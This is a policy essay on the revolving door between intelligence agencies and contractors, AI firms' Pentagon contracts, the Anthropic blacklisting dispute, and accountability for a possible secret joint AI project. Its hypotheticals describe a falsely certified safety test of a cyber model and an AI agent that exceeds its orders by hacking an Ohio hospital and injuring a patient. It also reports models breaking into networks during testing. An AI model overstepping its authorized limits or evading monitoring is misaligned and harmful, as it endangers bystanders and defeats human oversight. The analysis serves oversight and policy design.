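After such a hire, a firm's chance of winning a contract from the agency in a given year was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years earlier. A firm that used to have a 10 percent chance would then have a 17 to 19 percent chance. Hiring someone who had left the agency more than two years before made no difference, which suggests that firms benefit from a former official's knowledge or connections only while these are recent.

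Emery and Faccio conclude that firms hire former officials mainly for what they know, not as a reward. But firms were 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire, as one would expect if officials were doing favors. The economists doubt this explanation because a firm might hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won, and because the effect was no stronger for presidential appointees, who had the most power to do favors. These points are reasonable, but they don't rule out favors by the mid-ranking officials who run most purchases.

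The study also can't separate expertise from influence. Emery and Faccio's "knowledge" explanation includes personal connections, so an engineer who understands an agency's needs and a former boss who relies on old loyalties would produce the same result.

Emery and Faccio also found that after hiring a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mostly in simple contracts, where unforeseen difficulties are an unlikely explanation. Firms may be bidding low to win, then relying on the former official's knowledge of how the agency handles requests for more money. In *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, a summary for general readers, Emery and Faccio put the added cost at nearly $30 billion over the study period.

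That figure covers the whole executive branch. Public contract records leave out classified purchases, so nobody outside government can repeat the analysis for intelligence work. The effect could be smaller in intelligence because agencies already know their few suppliers well, or larger because fewer outsiders can see the renegotiations.

### The case for letting people move

Movement between agencies and contractors can bring scarce knowledge to both. Someone who has run a signals intelligence program knows things that a company can't learn from a published contract, and an executive who has built secure networks may be well suited to protecting the government's. GAO accepts that both sides benefit, because contractors gain skills and the Defense Department can communicate better with people who understand it. Very long cooling-off periods might also discourage good people from taking government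 jobs.

Some evidence supports this view. The economist Eliet-Doillet studied former officials who joined venture capital firms. She used the 2019 government shutdown, which pushed skilled people to leave government, to separate the effect of the hires from other causes. Startups that worked directly with a former official won nearly $1 million more in federal awards and were 8 percentage points more likely to raise further money. She attributes the hiring to expertise rather than favors. Emery and Faccio also cite research showing that banks took fewer risks after hiring a former financial regulator.

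A former official's expertise can explain why a company wins more work, but it explains less well why simple contracts then become more expensive. Much of what the official sells may be knowledge of the agency itself, such as who makes the decisions and how much they will pay, which is valuable to the company but has little benefit for the public.

### From intelligence agencies to AI companies

AI companies have also begun to recruit former intelligence officials. General Paul Nakasone retired as head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command in February 2024, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, appointed him to its board that June. He also joined the board's safety and security committee. The company said his knowledge of cybersecurity would help it protect its systems, which is plausible, since foreign spies want to steal them. Edward Snowden called the appointment a betrayal and told people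 not to trust OpenAI.

Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board was legal, and the rules did not stop him from telling its members how NSA officials think. They did bar him from pressing OpenAI's case with the NSA for one year and, because of his rank, from lobbying on Defense Department business for two years.

In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, which weakens the case that Nakasone's influence won OpenAI the contract. He also probably did not persuade OpenAI to accept military work, since the company had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, before he arrived.

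In June 2025, the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and then an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the Army part-time on new technology and could keep their civilian jobs.

Cooling-off periods are little use here because they begin when someone leaves government, and these executives worked for the Army and their companies at the same time. The Army said they would not work on projects involving their own employers. That addresses the most direct conflict, but an executive who advises the Army to buy much more AI of every kind may help his company without mentioning it. His advice may also be excellent. The Army wanted these executives for their outlook, so it has little reason to object when that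 outlook shapes their advice.

Section 605 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the CIA, the NSA and three other agencies to each choose two employees a year to spend a year at an organization that works on cutting-edge technology, which could include an AI company. Afterward, the employees would have to serve in the intelligence community for two years or repay the cost. They would also have to agree not to misuse what they knew about their agency's purchases for the host's benefit.

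The Pentagon has run a similar program for nearly three decades, according to Jacobin's *The Publicly Funded Defense Contractor Revolving Door* (2024), a critical account. Truthdig's *The Pentagon Is Quietly Enlisting Its Officers in Corporate America* reports that one naval commander spent most of a year at the consulting firm McKinsey and afterward recommended that the government make more use of consultants, because "outsourcing is a positive action." He may have reached that view honestly, and nobody needed to offer him a job for it, but his case is about as close as public evidence comes to showing that a shared outlook influences officials' advice.

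Ten fellows a year could give the intelligence agencies badly needed staff who can tell when an AI company is exaggerating. The proposed safeguards deal mainly with leaks of purchasing information to the host company. Section 605 would not stop a returning fellow from helping to choose between the host and its competitors, though general ethics rules might for a time. It would also let the fellow join the host once the two years were up. Congress could bar fellows from decisions about their hosts for those two years without losing much of the expertise it wants.

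## How these rules would apply to a classified AI project run with private companies

AI companies that hire former intelligence officials also sell to the agencies those officials left. Some people want the government to go further and build very advanced AI in secret with these companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that such a project exists, so any assessment of its accountability has to start from existing contracts and the rules that already cover contractors.

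### What AI companies already do for the government

The largest known agreements are the Defense Department's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's AI office announced that the companies were to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision (CDAO, 2025). Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* identifies the awards as two-year "other transaction" agreements. Congress lets the department use these for prototypes, and they generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, including its ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions.

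The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under all four agreements, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats. They agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and to provide "risk forecasting," or predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead. The arrangement resembles the CIA's with James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who evaluated their own interrogation techniques. But a developer may be the only one who knows much about a model it hasn't released, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask it.

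In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The amended contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. Engineers who did the same at an intelligence agency would look much like core contract personnel. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the document.

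On May 1 the department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter that the department had given "virtually no details" of the terms. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

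Less is known about work for the intelligence agencies themselves. The journalist Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023 and that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command. In June 2026 a presidential memo directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

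AI companies also reach the agencies through older contractors. In June 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton and OpenAI announced a partnership that gives Booz Allen's engineers special training, technical help and an early look at OpenAI's product plans. *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) explains that the two companies will share what they learn about customers' missions and the models' performance. If an AI system from this partnership failed at an agency, officials would have to work out whether the model was defective or Booz Allen had installed it badly. The two companies could blame each other, as contractors and the Army did after Abu Ghraib.

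### The dispute over terms of use

Anthropic refused to put its models on classified military networks unless the contract banned their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department insisted on the right to use them for "all lawful purposes." In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts.

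The courts have disagreed about whether the two designations of Anthropic were lawful. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of an important operation. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

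The department has a reasonable democratic argument, since voters can remove the president who directs the armed forces but not the head of a software company. But a standard of "lawful" use permits a great deal. Warren notes that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons and that the department regularly buys commercial data about Americans. A supplier that refuses some lawful uses is therefore acting as an unelected check on the government.

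The dispute also shows how hard it can be to replace an AI supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 10, about six months after the designation, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, who runs the department's research and engineering, said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model.

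Outsiders could not easily find out what Anthropic's competitors had agreed to. The records released to The Intercept included a contract document in which the department asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates," meaning models that would seldom refuse a military request. The government's lawyer first confirmed this was the signed version and later said it was not. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the department removed it. Neither side had released the final text when the article appeared.

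### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

Congress has already told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop standards for the AI they use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new Defense Department team that must write rules for testing models and assessing their security and performance. A separate section calls for standards for testing publicly available models that intelligence agencies use in classified settings.

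The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would go further. Three of its sections bear most directly on secret work with AI companies.

| Section | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | Create a three-year NSA pilot program to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the agencies or the military | The program could not set standards for developing or deploying AI |
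| 704 | Give outside researchers a secure NSA facility in which to test companies' models before deployment | A company would have to consent, and could ignore the resulting advice |
| 705 | Require a report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on novel uses of AI that agencies are considering for the next year | The reports would be classified, and would cover agencies' planned uses of AI rather than the training of new models |

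Section 701 would also bar the NSA from excluding a company for its political or ideological views. This provision may be a response to the Anthropic dispute. In July, the House intelligence committee approved its own bill, which also has AI among its priorities (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

These sections deal with sharing threat information, testing models and telling Congress about planned uses. They do not create a joint project or set rules for one.

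### Proposals for a joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a joint project in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government's relationship with the companies to resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than outright nationalization, and imagined a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. His main reasons for a government project were that China might steal the technology or build it first, and that a startup should not control something so powerful.

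In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. It proposed broad multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority for AI in defense supply orders. The recommendation covered money and speed but not who would supervise the companies.

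Others argued against the idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would respond if the United States raced for a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had argued in late 2024 that merging Western efforts into one project would concentrate too much power in it.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in his order to the Manhattan Project. The program brings together the Energy Department's laboratories and private AI companies. But its stated purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, so it is not the secret race to build general intelligence that the commission recommended.

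The official proposals of 2026 have been more modest. In its report on the intelligence bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee favored faster security clearances, or one-time access to secrets, for leading AI developers and researchers, and wanted them to exchange information with the government about foreign spying and sabotage. Such access would make a joint project easier to staff later, though the committee did not give this as a reason.

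### The argument that a joint project would be unaccountable

The case for worrying about a joint project rests on four premises:

1. Company staff would do the core work.
2. The present gaps in contractors' accountability would carry over to them.
3. Secrecy would weaken the outside checks that AI companies now face.
4. A failure could do much more harm than one in ordinary intelligence contracting.

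A classified AI project would very likely depend on private companies. They train the leading models and employ most of the people who know how to do it. An agency could hire some of those people, but it would struggle to match what the companies pay. Even the Manhattan Project used contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford. Officials could still reserve the main decisions for themselves, such as whether to connect a model to a live network. But they would need to know enough about the model to say no, and so far the Defense Department has been asking the companies to forecast the risks.

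The second premise is only partly true. The protections for staff who report wrongdoing would be as weak as they are for other intelligence contractors. They might be weaker still under an "other transaction" agreement, because the general whistleblower statutes refer to contracts and grants, and a company could argue that its agreement was neither. Most of the purchasing rules would also not apply to the agreement unless the agency wrote similar terms into it.

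Prosecutors would have less trouble with jurisdiction than they had over Abu Ghraib, because most of the work would probably take place in the United States. A company would also be easier to sue than an agency, since *Hencely* leaves it liable for harm that the government did not order or authorize. The government could reduce the pressure that lawsuits put on the company by promising to pay its damages. A 1958 law already lets the Defense Department and some other agencies make such promises for unusually hazardous work.

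Secrecy would remove some checks. Customers, academics and rival companies try out a commercial model, and reporters hear when something goes wrong, but none of them could examine a secret one. The project would have good reasons for secrecy, since a thief who copied a powerful model would have most of what the project had built. The intelligence committees could still ask questions and would receive regular reports under section 705.

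But committee members can be shut out too. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden tried to amend the classified part of the Senate's intelligence bill over activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling, nine votes to eight. Wyden wrote that they had not even let him discuss the activities. Because the activities are secret, the public can't judge whether his concerns were sound.

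The fourth premise depends on what the project builds, but some evidence already supports it. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. A model built to attack networks could do this more effectively. Many copies of it could also make the same mistake at once, while an abusive interrogator can hurt only the people he can reach.

However, higher stakes alone do not show that companies would do worse than government employees. A junior CIA officer was in charge of the site where Gul Rahman died. A secret AI laboratory staffed entirely by officials would have the same dangerous technology, just as little outside scrutiny and probably less expertise. The four premises support closing the gaps before a project begins, but anyone who wants to keep companies out would also have to show that the government could do the work more safely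 itself.

### Whether reputation would restrain the companies

Defenders of the AI companies can point out that these companies have more to lose than a traditional contractor. Booz Allen gets almost all of its revenue from the US government, while a contract worth up to $200 million is a small part of what a leading AI company earns. A scandal could drive away the AI company's commercial customers. Income from those customers also lets it refuse government work, as Anthropic did.

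In that dispute, Anthropic kept to its terms, but says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly reached agreements with the department. When one company refuses a use, the government may therefore still do the same thing with another company's model.

Reputation also restrains a company only if customers learn what happened. If a secret model caused a disaster and the government classified the details, the company might lose little business. A joint project could weaken competition too, particularly if it included all the leading companies, as some of its supporters imagine. Reputation does restrain companies that sell ordinary commercial AI, but I would not expect it to restrain them much in a project that customers cannot see.

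### The nuclear weapons laboratories as a precedent

The government has used contractors for some of its most dangerous secret work since 1943. Private organizations run Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. They employ the scientists, but the government owns the sites, the equipment and the weapons. This arrangement may be a closer precedent for a joint AI project than the use of contract analysts.

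Supervision is also much stronger than in most intelligence contracting. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, keeps its own staff at each laboratory and gives the contractor a yearly grade that affects its fee. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation. The government cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year by about 90 percent and later put the contract out to bid.

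The independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board inspects the nuclear facilities and publishes recommendations. It cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Energy must respond publicly. If a laboratory contractor punishes an employee for raising a nuclear safety concern, the employee can complain to the Labor Department and may eventually sue the company in federal court. Employees of intelligence contractors usually have no comparable right.

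In return, the government indemnifies the companies under the Price-Anderson Act, covering their liability for a nuclear accident even if their own carelessness caused it. The Energy Department can still fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules.

Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, is one example. Rockwell, which ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Neighbors sued Rockwell and the plant's previous operator, Dow, over plutonium contamination and settled 26 years later, in 2016, for $375 million. The government had agreed to indemnify both companies, so taxpayers paid most of the settlement.

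AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that would make this system hard to copy. A nuclear laboratory contractor does not sell bombs to other customers, but an AI company may develop its secret and commercial models with the same people, methods and computers, and would probably insist on owning much of the result. Inspectors can measure plutonium and have decades of experience handling it, while tests of what an AI model might do are much newer and less reliable. The government also has its own nuclear experts, but it would have to recruit AI experts before resident supervisors could do much good.

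### A skipped safety test

To see how the present rules would work together, suppose the NSA and an AI company are building a secret model that breaks into foreign computer networks. Their agreement requires the company to test whether the model stays within its assigned targets and leaves its monitoring software alone. One of the company's engineers finds a certificate stating that the model passed, but learns from the logs that nobody ran the test. The test takes three weeks, and the NSA plans to connect the model to live networks in ten days.

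She could start with a manager or with the NSA official who oversees the work. This is the quickest route because the official can postpone the launch. It works well if the official did not know about the missing test. It works less well if he quietly agreed to skip the test to meet a deadline, or hopes to work for the company one day, because he would then be partly responsible for the problem she is reporting.

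She could also go to an inspector general, who might persuade the NSA to wait. But if she used the formal procedure for reaching the intelligence committees, they might not receive her report until day 21, when the model had been running for 11 days. The company could argue that the missing test was only a minor breach of contract and didn't qualify for that procedure, but the false certificate would make her report much harder to dismiss.

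If officials did not give a whistleblower security instructions within seven days, section 306 of the Senate bill would let her go to the congressional committees without them. This would apply only if she had used the procedures of the intelligence community's inspector general or the CIA's. The Senate committee voted nine to eight against a broader whistleblower amendment by Senator Wyden.

Meanwhile the company might move her to other work, or the NSA might suspend her access because she had opened test logs outside her own project. She would then depend on an inspector general and the agency head to put it right.

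The remaining channels would mostly operate after the launch:

| Channel | What it could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Punish whoever knowingly signed the false certificate | Proof of what the signer knew may be secret |
| False Claims Act | Make the company pay up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties | The NSA may have known about the missing test and paid anyway |
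| Contract penalties | Withhold payment, end the agreement or debar the company | The NSA may have no other model ready |
| Lawsuit by a victim | Make the company pay damages | Nobody has been hurt yet, and a future victim may never learn of the test |
| Congress | Question officials or cut the project's money | The committees may hear too late or decline to act |
| A newspaper | Bring public pressure | The engineer could go to prison |

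A report under section 705 might not reveal the problem. It would have to list the tests an agency had done and those it still needed to do, but officials who believed the certificate would list this test as done.

An NSA employee who found the same logs would face the same 21-day wait and the same bar on going to the press. She would be harder to dismiss than the company engineer but would have no more power to stop the launch. The engineer's weaker job protection is a gap, because she may keep quiet for fear of being dismissed. The larger problem in this case is that the NSA accepted a certificate from the company that wanted to finish on time, and nobody independent had to see the test results before the launch.

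### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the NSA connects the untested model on schedule and tells it to enter a foreign ministry's network without touching any American systems. The model breaks into a hospital's computers in Ohio and uses them to hide the source of the attack. The computers fail, and a patient is badly hurt. No court has yet applied *Hencely* to an AI agent, so what follows is inferred from the decision's reasoning.

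*Hencely* suggests that the company cannot rely on the government's authority for something the government neither ordered nor authorized. The NSA had expressly forbidden the model to touch American systems, so neither the Yearsley defense nor Boyle preemption should protect the company. The patient would still have to prove that someone at the company was at fault. The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so a court would look at how people designed, tested and supervised it. The skipped test would be very strong evidence of negligence.

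The analysis changes a little if NSA staff operated the model and the company only supplied it. The patient could argue that the product was defective, and the company might invoke *Boyle*, which would require it to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the feature that caused the harm. An agency that asks for a model able to enter foreign networks has probably let the company decide how to keep the model within limits, much as the buyer in the Supreme Court's air conditioner example left the design to the manufacturer.

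The company would have a better argument if the NSA had demanded a model that almost never refused an order, and a refusal would have prevented the break-in, because the government would then have chosen the dangerous feature. The company would still lose the protection of *Boyle* if it had failed to disclose a danger that only it knew about. The risk forecasts in the Pentagon contracts could be important evidence. An honest forecast would help the company's defense, but a false test certificate would probably defeat it.

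The outcome is harder to predict when the government's instructions are vague, because a judge has more room to decide what they authorized. If the NSA told the model to use "whatever access you need," the company could claim that the government had authorized the break-in. It would probably lose under *Hencely*, because a broad goal is not an order to enter a hospital's computers. A contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would help the company even less if the break-in was illegal.

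Suing the United States might be no easier than suing the company. The patient would need to identify a careless government employee, and the government would argue that using the model was a discretionary decision. A criminal case could be even harder, because hacking laws generally punish people who act knowingly or intentionally. If nobody meant the model to enter the hospital's computers, prosecutors might be unable to charge anyone with the break-in, although they could charge whoever lied about the test.

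The rule in *Hencely* therefore fits AI agents fairly well in principle, since it depends on what the government decided, not on what the agent intended. In practice, the patient would have trouble proving what the instructions were. Section 703 of the Senate bill would require ODNI to consider rules for logging agents' actions and reversing unauthorized ones. It would also order a review of whether agencies can trace each action to the cleared person the agent acted for. A court could use good logs to determine who was responsible, if it could see them.

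### Safeguards and what each would fix

Some possible safeguards are already in bills or have been suggested by critics. Others could be borrowed from the weapons laboratories.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before a secret model is used | Khlaaf's criticism, the nuclear safety board and, in a voluntary form, section 704 | Companies judging their own models |
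| A named official who must accept the remaining risk in writing | The rules on inherently governmental work | Uncertainty about who approved a launch |
| A right to sue over retaliation | The Senate's contractor whistleblower bill | The engineer's dependence on the agency |
| Reports to Congress on secret models in development | An extension of section 705 | Committees learning of a model only when an agency plans to use it |
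| Secure logs of agents' instructions and actions | Section 703 | Disputes over what the government authorized |
| Indemnity combined with fines | The Price-Anderson Act | Victims going unpaid and companies having little reason to take care |
| More than one supplier | The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic | An agency's inability to drop a company |

Independent testing would help most in the skipped-test case, because the company's word would not be enough to allow a launch. For this to work, Section 704 would have to make testing compulsory for the project's models and give the testers the power to delay a launch, which even the nuclear safety board lacks. An official could overrule them in an emergency, provided he signed the decision and told the intelligence committees at once. The testers would also have to work for someone other than the agency that wanted the model, or they would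 face the same deadline as the company.

The right to sue would make the engineer more confident that speaking up would not ruin her. It should explicitly cover "other transaction" agreements. Even with this right, the agency would still control her clearance. Reports on models in development would help Congress only if the committees had staff who could tell a serious test from a superficial one.

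Indemnity needs the most care. Without it, a company might refuse to join the project, or a disaster might bankrupt it before it could pay the victims. With a complete indemnity, the company would have much less to fear from *Hencely*. Congress could require the company to pay the first part of any damages, and could deny it indemnity for harm caused by a test it had falsely certified.

Using several companies would make it easier to suspend one. The Pentagon took about six months to move most of its classified work to other suppliers, even though commercial alternatives already existed. A project with only one secret model would have nothing to switch to. But every additional company with access gives foreign spies another place to steal from, so agencies might reasonably keep a second supplier for finished models while limiting the most sensitive research to one company.
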